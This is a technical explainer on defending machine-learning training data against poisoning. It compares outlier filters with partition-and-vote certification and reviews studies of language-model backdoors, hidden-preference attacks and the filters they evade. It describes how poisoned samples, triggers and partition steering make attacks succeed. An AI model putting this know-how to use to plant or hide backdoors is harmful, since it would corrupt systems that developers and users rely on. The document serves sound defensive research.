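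Some attacks may not overfit. With the percentage of poison held fixed, certain older attacks grew stronger as the dataset got smaller, so splitting the data could make each model easier to poison with them. Wang and Feizi also expect attackers to look for poison that still works in small training sets. Any protection beyond what the certificate guarantees therefore needs the same adaptive testing as a filter.

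An attacker who can choose which partitions the poisoned images fall into needs fewer of them, and the certificate already allows for this. Suppose controlling one model takes 100 poisoned images, and 50 models would otherwise agree. If the hash spreads the poison evenly, the attacker needs about 5,000 images to control every model. An attacker who can steer the images needs to control only 26 models, which takes 2,600 images. Levine and Feizi's pixel-sum hash makes this steering easy.

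Wang and Feizi multiplied each pixel by a random weight, added the results, and took the remainder after dividing by a large prime number. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can't tell where an image will go. With two sets of weights, the chance that any two of the 1.28 million images would share a hash value was about 10⁻¹⁷, so the defender can also sort the images by hash value, which is faster than comparing them pixel by pixel.

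The best evidence that models overfit to poison at a much larger scale comes from language models, although it doesn't involve voting. Souly and colleagues trained their two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed, and the backdoor worked about equally well. If success depends on that number, an attacker facing three voting models could plant 750 documents instead of 250, which is still very few for the open web. Voting would then multiply the attacker's work by roughly the number of models, which may not be enough if poison is easy to produce.

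### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Training one small model shows how many partitions the data allow with a particular learning method. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that no defense, whatever learning method it uses, can tolerate more than on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned samples in a training set of *N*, where *n* is the number of clean samples the most data-efficient learner needs to make an accurate prediction.

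Suppose *N* is 50,000 and *n* is 1,000. The limit is then 50 poisoned samples, up to a constant factor that the conjecture leaves open, so it could be 25 or 150. If someone found a learner that needed only 500 samples, the limit would double.

The reasoning is that a learner needs about *n* samples to learn the task. If N/n of the *N* samples are poisoned, a random selection of *n* contains one poisoned sample on average. The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows how clean data are distributed and can insert and delete samples. It applies to each input separately, because some are harder than others. A handwritten 1 usually takes fewer examples to learn than an 8, so it should also tolerate more poison.

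DPA comes within a constant factor of this limit. With 50 partitions of 1,000 samples and models that agree by a wide margin, the certificate approaches 25 poisoned samples, which is on the order of N/n. If the conjecture is true, no defense can do better than DPA by more than a constant factor, and the way to tolerate more poison is to find learners that need less data.

Wang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and the road signs by adding stronger data augmentation, which means training on automatically altered copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, base models trained on half the data were as accurate as before, so *k* could double, and the vote tolerated about twice as many poisoned images at a similar certified accuracy. On the road signs, it tolerated more than three times as many. However, the researchers also trained for at least three times as many passes over the data and used much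 smaller batches, so augmentation may not explain the whole improvement.

Another test started from a defense that had tolerated more poison than DPA. The conjecture implies that such a defense must contain a more data-efficient learner. This one classified images by their nearest neighbors, using hand-designed features that describe edges. When Wang and colleagues replaced DPA's base models with nearest-neighbor classifiers that used the same features, DPA became about as robust as the other defense.

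The conjecture has no general proof, but Wang and colleagues support it with proofs for three simplified kinds of classification problem. In one, the *m* possible inputs have unrelated labels, so a model can only memorize them. It needs on the order of *m* samples before it is likely to have seen a given input. An attacker can replace all the examples of that input by altering about 1/*m* of the data, because the input makes up only that share.

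They also argue more generally that telling apart two data sources that differ by 1% takes on the order of 100 samples or more, and that an attacker who alters about 1% of a dataset can make one source look like the other. But this gives only a minimum for *n*, and noisy labels can require far more samples.

Suppose 51% of annotators label a certain sign "stop", 49% label it "speed limit", and the training set contains a million of these labels. The majority among about 4,100 labels is right 90% of the time, so N/n is about 1,000,000/4,100, or 244. The majority among all million labels would stay correct even if nearly 20,000 wrong labels were inserted. The difference between N/n and this number grows as the labels get noisier, so no constant factor can account for it, and the conjecture seems to need an exception for such data. DPA with 244 partitions would certify only about 98 changes,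 so a single rule applied to all the data would be far more robust than a vote among models trained on parts of it.

The limit also describes an attacker who concentrates on one input, while an indiscriminate attack has to damage many predictions at once. The certificate assumes that one poisoned sample is always enough to control a model, but the harm an indiscriminate attack can do within each partition depends on the task, according to *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023). With 1,200 partitions of the handwritten digits, the certificate can't exceed 600 changes, or 1% of the data, but an indiscriminate attack may need much more poison than that to do serious damage.

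## Protecting the fine-tuning of language models

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining on a huge collection of text teaches it language and general knowledge. Fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset then teaches it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or use particular tools. Outside contractors often supply the fine-tuning data, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate these contractors.

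Both defenses are harder to apply to language models than to image classifiers. Poisoned text can look ordinary, so a filter may have no wrong label or strange patch to find. Voting is harder because the output is a sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so even similar models will seldom generate identical text. The models can vote on one token at a time instead, but then every model has to run for every token.

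A pretrained model can learn a new task from few examples, so partitioning can split the same amount of fine-tuning data among more base models. However, the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. The base models all start from the same pretrained model, so they share any backdoor it already contains.

### Eleven defenses against Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that gives a model a hidden liking for a chosen person, country or religion. They paired instructions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, with short, apparently harmless answers. In one sample, the instruction is to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the answer is "59°". Unless they state otherwise, every sample in their datasets is poisoned.

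The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. They asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favorite religion, leader or country, and counted how often it named the target. The attack succeeded with nearly every combination of model and target, while models trained on clean data almost never named the target.

One of the 11 defenses is a control that removes a random 10% of the data. Two filters look for unusual word frequencies, and two use a language model to judge each sample. In each pair, one filter uses no information about the attack and the other is tailored to it. The tailored judge, for example, receives a full description of the attack and its target. Another defense has a language model rewrite every answer. The other five are activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE, a general outlier detector called isolation forest, and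 a classifier trained on real samples of the poison.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after some of these defenses.

| Defense | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Informed word-frequency filter | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Informed judge | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Rewriting every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
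| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Rewriting cut attack success by at least half for three targets, and the classifier stopped the pro-Stalin attack completely, but neither helped when the target was the United Kingdom. Rewriting was also less effective on the larger GPT-4.1, which still named Reagan 60% of the time, compared with 80% after random removal. Each percentage comes from only 50 questions, so small differences are unreliable.

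The word-frequency filters and judges removed less than 6% of the poisoned samples, but they did much better against other attacks. Both kinds found every poisoned sample in an older attack that inserts an odd word, and the informed judge also found all the poisoned samples in several subtler attacks.

These tests are unusually hard for a filter because every sample is poisoned, so removing 6% of them leaves a dataset that is still fully poisoned. In a mixed dataset, a filter could lower the poisoned share, but only if it removed poisoned samples at a higher rate than clean ones. The uninformed judge removed at most 1.2% of the poisoned samples and flagged 7.8% of a separate clean dataset. At those rates, it would discard 300 of 25,000 poisoned samples and 1,950 of 25,000 clean ones, raising the poisoned share from 50% to 51.7%.

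Draganov and colleagues tested a mixture of this size, using a version of the attack in which the bias appears mainly when the prompt mentions Reagan. The informed judge and the rewriting failed in this test too.

Questioning the finished model worked better against the simple attack. A second language model flagged the answers as suspicious in every test of a poisoned model, but also in 30% of tests of a clean one. Direct questions were much less effective when the bias depended on a trigger. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poison, and their results cover only datasets of short answers.

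### When the percentage matters and when the count does

In a separate experiment, Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 on mixtures of poisoned and clean samples in different proportions, with Catholicism as the target. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both are 40% poisoned, so the percentage appears to matter more than the number of poisoned samples. However, the evidence is limited to one model, one target and a twofold change in dataset size.

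Souly and colleagues found the opposite for simple backdoors, over a much wider range of dataset sizes. In their pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a backdoor that switches the answer from English to German succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. Ninety samples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The number of poisoned samples was also the most important factor when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests.

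The number of poisoned samples an attack needs depends on the training settings. For the 1,000-sample dataset, it fell from 90 to 20 when Souly and colleagues increased sixteenfold the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step.

They also found that later training can weaken these backdoors. When they fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 further examples that answered German questions in English, attack success fell below 30%. They did not show that a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic safety training. They also tested only simple behaviors, and more complex behaviors might need more poisoned data.

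The trigger may explain why the two attacks behave so differently. Ordinary clean samples don't contain the trigger, so they don't contradict the rule that it should lead to German. Phantom Transfer's basic version has no trigger, so clean answers to the same kinds of prompt may pull the model back toward neutrality. The result would then depend on the balance between clean and poisoned data. This is a guess, but it fits a result in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), where replacing 5% to 20% of a biased model's output with trusted data weakened the preference that a second model learned from it. The replacement also reduced the skills that the second model gained. It lowered both the number and the percentage of biased samples, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

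Clean data can even strengthen an attack that uses a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers that carried a hidden tendency to answer in German. Each prompt contained the trigger, the name Michael. After this training, the model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists with other names or no name, it answered in German on 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

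Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the poison can't learn whether the German tendency goes with the number task or the name, because the two always appear together. The clean lists contain the same task without the name, so they isolate the name as the cause.

This attack depends on both the number and the percentage of poisoned samples. In a dataset of 30,000 samples, its success rate peaked at 59% when 30% of the samples were poisoned and was zero when all of them were. In a related experiment, the attack nearly failed with 100 poisoned samples but worked with 600, despite plenty of clean data in both cases. A defender who trains a test model only on the suspicious samples could therefore wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

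### Certifying that a harmful output cannot appear

Mihnea Ghitu and Matthew Wicker adapted DPA to generated text in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They distinguish stability, which guarantees that no token of the answer can change, from validity, which guarantees that a particular harmful output cannot appear. If poisoning changes "You should clean the surface" to "To clean the surface", the answer is no longer stable, but it is still harmless unless it goes on to recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

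For stability, they use DPA's ordinary vote gap, with ties counted against the leading token. For validity, they introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), which calculates how many votes an attacker must move to a chosen token to make it win. The attacker does best by taking votes from the leading token until it is tied with the second, then from both until they are tied with the third, and so on.

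Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of a reply to a harmful request. "Sorry" gets 12 votes, "I" gets 6 and "As" gets 2. The attacker wants the reply to begin with "Sure", which has none.

| Samples changed | Sorry | I | As | Sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

"Sorry" leads "I" by six votes, so the stability certificate is 2. With a third change, three votes could have moved from "Sorry" to "I", producing a 9 to 9 tie. Making "Sure" win is harder because it has to catch up with both "Sorry" and "I". It is still behind after five changes, but after six it could win a three-way tie. The validity certificate for "Sure" is therefore 5.

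Longer answers need a certificate for every token, because changing one token changes the context for all later ones. If four tokens have stability certificates of 9, 7, 3 and 8, the whole answer has the smallest of these, 3, as its certificate. To check a harmful phrase, the defender gives the models the phrase's opening words, has them vote on the next token, and repeats this for each remaining token. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest certificate. This is cautious, because an attacker has to win every vote to produce the exact phrase.

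A validity certificate covers only the outputs on the defender's list. If the list contains "mix bleach with ammonia", the certificate doesn't exclude the paraphrase "combine ammonia and bleach". Validity is easier to use when the harmful outputs form a short, complete list, such as the wrong tools an assistant could call.

Ghitu and Wicker tested both guarantees on preference data, pairs of answers with one marked as better. They split a public dataset into 20 partitions and fine-tuned three small models on each. The table gives the share of test prompts whose first token was certified, using the ordinary vote for stability and TPA for validity.

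| Model | Guarantee | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Stability | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% |
| OLMo-1B | Validity | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | Stability | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | Validity | 100% | 98.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Stability | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Validity | 100% | 95.6% | 38.6% |

The guarantee for a whole answer is much weaker. The ordinary vote certified only about the first six tokens as stable on average against one changed sample, and less than one token against nine changed samples. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised the average for one changed sample to about eight. The validity guarantee, which rules out the harmful text, lasted longer, covering 20 to 25 tokens against one changed sample and eight or nine tokens against nine.

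### Five hundred models for one answer

The largest certificates come from a test in which a model chooses the right software tool for a request. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples among 500 partitions and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each, so each model learned from only 100 examples. The models' vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker don't compare this result with a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, which would show how much partitioning reduced accuracy.

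The median validity certificate was 249 changes, or 0.5% of the dataset. This is close to the maximum possible with 500 votes, so the models were nearly unanimous on at least half of the test requests, though not necessarily correct.

The original model took 0.3 seconds to answer, while the 500 models took 150 seconds when one graphics card ran them in turn. Running them in parallel could cut the time to 0.3 seconds, but this needs far more hardware and doesn't reduce the total computation. In a token-by-token vote, all the models must also finish one token before any can start the next.

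Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model, so that the models share the layers below, made the ensemble up to 5.9 times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163. Voting on phrases of several tokens also saves time. Phrases of five tokens cut the computation for validity to about a fifth, but models with slightly different wording may split their votes, which shrinks the certificate.

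### Twenty models against 10% poison

Ghitu and Wicker also tested an attack far larger than any certificate from 20 models could cover. They poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that a trigger in the prompt would make the model mention a chosen subject, then compared one model trained on all the data with a vote among 20 models trained on separate partitions.

The vote reduced attack success for all four subjects and all three kinds of model. With OLMo-1B and Donald Trump as the subject, for example, the success rate fell from 35.7% to 1.49%. When the models generated text more randomly, the highest success rate against the vote was 5.73%, compared with 48.9% against the single model in the same case.

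Each partition still contained about 10% poison on average, so a lower percentage can't explain the improvement. However, the single model trained for 5,000 steps, while each model in the ensemble trained for 250. This kept the total computation equal but gave each ensemble model far less opportunity to learn the backdoor. At 80 examples per step, an OLMo model in the ensemble processed about 2,000 poisoned examples, counting repeats, while the single model processed about 40,000.

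Even 2,000 is far more than the 50 to 90 samples that worked in Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments. Those experiments used a different backdoor and a different kind of training, so one number can't be used to predict the other. Measuring attack success for each of the 20 models before they vote would show how much of the improvement came from the smaller datasets and shorter training, and how much came from the vote. A developer would also need to check that the ensemble learned the intended preferences as well as the single model did, because short training could weaken those too.

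### What partitioning does to each attack

Partitioning should work well against a backdoor that needs a fixed number of poisoned samples. Suppose an attacker inserts 90 poisoned samples into a dataset of 10,000, which was enough to poison GPT-3.5 Turbo. Splitting the data among 20 models leaves an average of 4.5 poisoned samples in each partition of 500. Poisoned samples still make up 0.9% of the data, but none of the models is likely to get close to 50 of them.

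If each model still needs 50 to 90 poisoned samples, the attacker must insert 1,000 to 1,800 to backdoor all 20 models, or 550 to 990 if they can direct the samples to just 11. Souly and colleagues did not test datasets as small as 500 samples, so the number needed might differ at that size.

Phantom Transfer should be harder to stop by voting among models. If a defender splits 52,000 poisoned samples among 20 models, each model trains on 2,600 samples, all of them poisoned. If the attack's success depends on the percentage of samples that are poisoned, every model will learn the same preference and the vote will preserve it. This is an inference, since no published test of voting against Phantom Transfer seems to exist.

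*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect support. It studies how a model's hidden preferences pass to other models through its output, by fine-tuning copies of a base model on output for several different tasks. The method assumes that a hidden preference changes every copy in much the same way, while the changes needed for each task vary. It identified and suppressed hidden animal preferences without advance knowledge of what they were. Averaging the copies' changes would leave such a preference in place, and a vote among the copies probably would too.

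The test with 10% poisoned preference data is a reason for caution about this inference, because the attack almost disappeared there even though the percentage also stayed the same. Phantom Transfer might also weaken if each model has too little data to learn the preference. The smallest datasets in the mixture experiment had 5,000 samples, whereas splitting the full dataset into 500 partitions would leave only about 104 in each. A defender can check this by running the test for poisoning overfitting on a single partition of known poison.

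The attack that clean data strengthens falls between these cases. Clarke and colleagues used 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones. Splitting these among 20 models would give each model about 250 poisoned lists and 5,000 clean ones. Each partition would keep the contrast that makes the attack work, but 250 poisoned lists might be too few for it to succeed.

### Giving each supplier its own model

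A random split spreads one bad supplier's data across all the models. If the developer knows where each sample came from, they can instead train one model per supplier, so the bad data reaches only one model. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Defense via Consensus*.

They combined the models' predictions at every token. In one version, a token becomes more likely than in the original model only if every supplier's model makes it more likely, and then only by the smallest increase. Suppose the original model gives a token a probability of 10%, and two fine-tuned models give it 40% and 12%. The combined score is 12%, before the scores are rescaled to add up to 100%. If the second model had left the token at 10%, the score would have stayed at 10%, however high the first model's probability was.

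One experiment used two datasets that taught a model to end its answers with a joke. The first dataset also carried a hidden preference for pandas, and the second for eagles. The final model ended 86% of its answers with a joke, but its preference for the two animals was only about half a percentage point above the original model's. Narang and colleagues also tested four datasets that taught a useful language task, up to three of which contained harmful medical advice. The final model gave bad advice in at most 5% of its medical answers, and its accuracy on the language task was over 86%, up from 66% before fine-tuning.

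Some aggregation defenses use the models' combined predictions to write a new set of training answers, then fine-tune a single model on them, so users run only that model. The vote certificate doesn't cover this model, because poison that changes even a few of the new answers also changes the data it is trained on.

Requiring every model to agree also discards useful behavior if even one supplier's data doesn't teach it. Narang and colleagues therefore tested a looser rule that needs the support of only three of the four models. When one of the four datasets contained harmful medical advice, 1 of 80 medical answers was bad. The number rose to 13 with two such datasets and 36 with three.

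An attacker who poses as several suppliers could create this kind of agreement on purpose. Narang and colleagues have not tested the rule against suppliers who know it and design their data to evade it.

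## Choosing between a filter and a vote

A defender can settle much of the choice between a filter and a vote before paying for either.

### Six questions to answer in order

1. Which attacks are plausible? A filter will probably catch someone who copies a published attack with pasted patches and wrong labels. An attacker who knows the filter can design poison that passes it, and Hammoudeh (2023), in *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, says that most existing defenses rest on experiments alone and are easy to evade in this way. If the likely attacker is skilled and has a strong motive, a vote is the better choice.

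2. How many samples could the attacker control? A contractor who supplies 2,000 samples can poison all of them, while a stranger may manage to get only a few dozen into a scraped dataset. A small number favors a vote, because *k* models can certify at most k/2 changes and because many filters struggle to find very rare poison. A large number favors a filter, although the poison it misses may still be enough for the attack. If all the poison would probably arrive in one period, the defender can split the data by date. Wang and Feizi mention a method of this kind, Temporal Aggregation, which trains the base models on data from different time frames. An attacker with access for one week then reaches only the models that use that week's data, however many samples they insert.

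3. Do verified clean data exist? SAGE needed 22 verified images for CIFAR-10 and SCR needed 300. If experts can check a set like that, with examples from every rare group, the defender can use some of the best filters. A vote needs no verified training data, so their absence favors a vote. Both defenses need a trustworthy test set.

4. How much data does the task need? The test with one small model answers this, but the defender should look at its accuracy in each class, since a good average can hide a class that the model no longer recognizes. If the result is poor even with a few partitions, the defender should use a filter.

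5. Does anyone require a proven bound? Of the two defenses, only a vote normally gives one for a neural network. The defender should first write down how many changes the proof must cover, because a certificate for nine changes is little help against someone who can make 500. If the data don't allow enough partitions, the defender can collect more, merge the classes into coarser ones, or give up the proof.

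6. What may each answer cost? A model trained on filtered data costs no more to run than an undefended one. A vote usually costs several times as much, even with narrower networks. A hospital that classifies a few hundred scans a day can afford that, but a chat service that has to run all the models for every token may not be able to.

A defender who has too little data can't use a vote, and one who firmly requires a proof can't use a filter, whatever the other answers are. The remaining answers are matters of degree. If they are evenly balanced, the defender should probably start with a filter, because it takes less effort to try and is easier to undo.

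| | Filter | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Poisoned samples score differently from clean ones | Poison changes too few votes to alter the result |
| Guarantee | Usually none for neural networks | At most k/2 insertions or deletions per prediction |
| Typical failure | Poison that resembles clean data | Base models too weak to agree on the right answer |
| Data lost | Some clean samples (3% to 27% for the three filters in the RPP table) | None, but each model sees only 1/k of the data |
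| Training cost | Often a preliminary model as well as the final one | About the same as one model, or less with narrower networks |
| Inference cost | One model | Up to *k* times as much |

### Harm to small groups

Either defense can make a model worse for a small group within the data while overall accuracy hardly changes. *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* (Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues, 2022) evaluated several defenses and found that many made models more robust to poison but less fair between subpopulations. An extended version from 2023 reached the same conclusion. These results are a reason to measure this harm for any defense, but they don't show whether a filter or a vote causes less of it.

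The 2022 paper proposed a new measure of the harm, which the 2023 version describes as an adapted fairness metric. Their measure may be close to one in Armory's *Poisoning*, the documentation of a software testbed. Researchers in DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* program, which the US military's research agency funded, devised two measures for that testbed in 2022. A separate, pretrained model first divides each class into typical samples, C₁, and unusual ones, C₂. If f(C) is the number of samples that the filter removes from a group *C*, and m(C) the number that the final model classifies correctly, then

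filter bias = f(C₁)/|C₁| − f(C₂)/|C₂|

model bias = m(C₁)/|C₁| − m(C₂)/|C₂|

A value of 0 means the two groups fare equally well. Suppose a class contains 900 typical stop signs and 100 unusual ones, such as faded signs. A filter that removes 45 typical signs (5%) and 30 unusual ones (30%) has a bias of −0.25, although it removes only 7.5% of the class. Filter bias is undefined for a vote because a vote removes no data, but a defender can compute model bias for both defenses.

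Splitting samples into typical and unusual only approximates the groups that matter to people. Any filter that removes outliers should score badly on this split, even if the outliers are just blurred photographs. When the defender knows the real groups, measuring accuracy in each one is better.

### A filter that removed rare images

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, did this for EPIc, a filter that repeatedly removes training samples whose gradients are isolated from the rest. They used two datasets. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of land birds and water birds, most of them against the expected background, and water birds on land are the rarest group. The other dataset has about 16,000 celebrity faces that the model had to classify as blond or not, and blond men are the rarest group.

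EPIc generally removed images from the rarest group about as fast as it removed poisoned images, and it removed images from well-represented groups much more slowly. By the time it had removed most of the poison, it had also removed most of the rarest group.

To find out how much this mattered, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared ordinary EPIc with a version that could not remove underrepresented images. Ordinary EPIc lowered accuracy in the worst-performing group from 54.8% to 40.5% on the faces, and by 3 to 7 percentage points on the birds. Overall accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points. Each figure is an average of only three runs. The result for the faces is still fairly clear, but the drops on the birds are about as large as the variation between runs.

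Removing the rare images added almost no security. The attack success rate on the face data was 0.3% when EPIc kept the rare images and 0.1% when it removed them. But keeping them requires labels that identify the rare groups, and an attacker who could forge those labels might also keep poisoned images from being removed.

Most of the disadvantage also came from ordinary training rather than the filter. Even when EPIc kept every underrepresented image, accuracy in the worst group was only 50% to 59%, compared with 94% to 96% overall. Ordinary training does badly on these groups because the data contains so few examples of them.

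Giving rare images more weight in training can help a model learn them, but it can also amplify poison. Just Train Twice, which needs no group labels, trains a first model and then repeats the images that it misclassifies. On the poisoned faces, it picked out 96.7% of the blond men but also 99.9% of the poisoned images. The backdoor then succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poison out of the repeated images. Adding EPIc did not solve the problem, because it could not remove enough poison to stop the attack without leaving too few rare images to amplify.

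Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a model fits some poison worse than it fits any genuine group. Suppose a model with two classes gives the correct label an average probability of 95% in the group it classifies best. If an attacker flips the labels of images from that group, the model gives the flipped labels an average of only 5%. It fits a genuine group better even if it gives that group's correct labels an average of 30%. A method that repeats badly fitted images will therefore select this poison before any rare group.

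That result is encouraging for filters, since a filter that removes the worst-fitted images would remove this poison first. The defender would still need to know how many images to remove. The proof covers flipped labels, so it doesn't show that the filter would remove clean-label poison first.

When an attack targets a small group, filtering can make the damage worse. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks (2020)* reports this for TRIM, a filter that keeps the samples a model fits best. The poison had biased the model so strongly that TRIM mistook the group's genuine samples for the attack.

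Other kinds of filter may do less harm. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues believe that filters that look for samples that are unusually easy to learn, as HARVEY does, would spare rare ones. But a backdoor with few poisoned samples may not be easy to learn, so such a filter could miss it. The researchers also suspect that filters that use a small verified set will discard rare samples unless the set includes enough of them. They did not test either idea.

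### Why a vote may ignore rare samples

The argument that voting harms small groups is based on arithmetic rather than an experiment. Suppose a dataset has 20 images of a rare road sign and the defender splits it into 50 partitions. On average, about 33 partitions will contain no image of the sign, so the models trained on them won't learn to recognize it. Most of the other 17 models will have seen it only once. Even if all 17 recognize it, the other 33 can outvote them by predicting the same, more common sign.

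How much splitting the data harms a rare group depends on how many of the group's examples each model gets. If 5,000 images are split among 16 models, each gets about 312, which may be plenty. The harm is harder to predict for rare groups that have no label of their own, such as faded stop signs, because models that have never seen one may still recognize it from ordinary stop signs.

Verified samples partly solve this problem. The certificate covers only changes that the attacker can make, so a defender can add the same verified images to every partition without weakening it, as long as the attacker cannot alter them. If experts have checked all 20 images of the rare sign, each of the 50 models can train on the full set.

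Defenders also detect the two kinds of harm differently. A filter produces a list of removed samples, which the defender can sort by class or source to see which groups are losing data. A vote produces no such list, so the defender has to test the combined model on labeled examples from each group.

### Why published results are hard to compare

It is difficult for a defender to look up the better defense in a published comparison. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) explain why in *SoK*, a systematization of existing research. They reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences, and recorded how each paper tested its defense.

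Over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on full ImageNet. The two most common attacks, BadNets and Blend, date from 2017, and the newest of the top five dates from 2021. Only about 58% of the defenses were tested against an adaptive attacker. Nine of the 183 papers measured how well the attack was hidden, and about 5% reported the defense's running time.

Many papers also didn't report how the defense affected the model's accuracy on clean data. At AI conferences, about 65% of them reported attack success but only 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%. Clean accuracy matters because a defense can achieve a low attack success rate by ruining the model, so that it learns nothing, including the backdoor.

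Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments on about 15 defenses, using five attacks, four network designs and three datasets. The results depended heavily on the setting. Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, did best on ImageNet, where attack success was at most about 1% and accuracy was roughly 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, it reduced accuracy to 12.6% even when no data was poisoned, while spectral signatures left accuracy at 69.1%.

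Spectral signatures had the opposite weakness. On CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and networks, attack success after filtering was 41% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned and 95% when 20% was. A defender's choice between the two filters would have depended on the measure, since spectral signatures did better on accuracy and Metasift did better on attack success on ImageNet.

Abad and colleagues ran these tests with each defense's default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably understated what several defenses could do. But a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune a defense against it, so results with default settings may be closer to real use than the tuned results in the original papers. Attack success also varied widely across ten repeats of the same test for more than half of the defenses, so a single published run may be misleading.

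None of the defenses they tested was a vote. Papers on voting mostly report certified accuracy, while papers on filters report detection rates and attack success. If a vote is correct and certified on half of the test images against nine changes, and a filter reduces the success of one attack to 2%, neither figure shows which defense is better. To compare them, the defender has to run both on the same data with the same attacks and the same number of poisoned samples, then measure attack success, accuracy in each class, training time, and time per answer. One run should contain no poison, since most models will be trained on data without any.

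### A small medical dataset with rare diagnoses

Suppose a hospital group has 6,000 scans with eight possible diagnoses, and the rarest diagnosis has 60 scans. The main worry is that someone could take over an account at one clinic and upload 50 poisoned scans.

A certificate against 50 insertions would need at least 100 models that all agreed, each trained on 60 scans. About 55 of those models would have no training examples of the rarest diagnosis. With five models, each would have about 12 examples, but the certificate could cover at most two insertions. Training one model per clinic would not help much if a single specialist clinic supplied most of the rare cases, because the other models would outvote that clinic's model.

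The hospital should therefore use a filter. It has experts who can verify scans, and it would need 240 for a reference set with 30 per diagnosis, the number SCR used for each class. For the rarest diagnosis, it would need those 30 scans and perhaps 15 more for testing, so it may as well verify all 60 and exempt them from filtering. Staff should compare each file with the scanner's own records, because professional annotators missed many clean-label images by eye in the study that Han and colleagues cite.

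The hospital can then filter the common diagnoses, where losing 5% of the clean scans does less damage. Results on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to scans, so before relying on the filter, the hospital should test it by planting several backdoors in a copy of the data, including some designed to pass the filter.

Measuring the harm to the rarest diagnosis will be difficult. If the model gets 12 of the 15 test scans right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is about 52% to 96%, so a fall of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed. The hospital can narrow this interval by retraining several times with different scans held out, until it has tested the model on all 60.

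If a regulator required a proof, the hospital would need more data or an easier task. Sorting scans into normal and abnormal might take fewer examples per model, but the models would no longer give a diagnosis.

### A large scraped dataset with a few coarse classes

Suppose a company wants to sort 20 million scraped photographs into people, animals, vehicles, buildings and food, with 4 million in each class. An attacker might place 400 poisoned images on websites that the scraper visits.

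The main objection to a filter is that the poison is very rare. False positives matter less, because the company could tolerate losing 5% of its clean images. If all 400 poisoned images are in one class, they make up 0.01% of it. Spectral signatures would find them only if the average features of poisoned and clean images were about 100 standard deviations apart. A filter such as RPP avoids this problem because it scores each image by its own behavior, but an adaptive attacker could still design images to pass it.

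A vote looks more promising. With 100 partitions, each model would have 200,000 images, and the company can train one such model to see whether that is enough. If the leading class typically got 90% of the votes and the runner-up 5%, the certificate would cover about 42 changes. Covering all 400 images with the same percentage margin would take more than 940 models.

The company can get a more useful certificate by hashing the website's name instead of the image. All the photographs from one site then go into the same partition, and the certificate counts sites. If the attacker's 400 images came from 20 sites, a certificate of 42 sites would cover them all, however many images each site held. The same proof applies, with a site in place of a sample.

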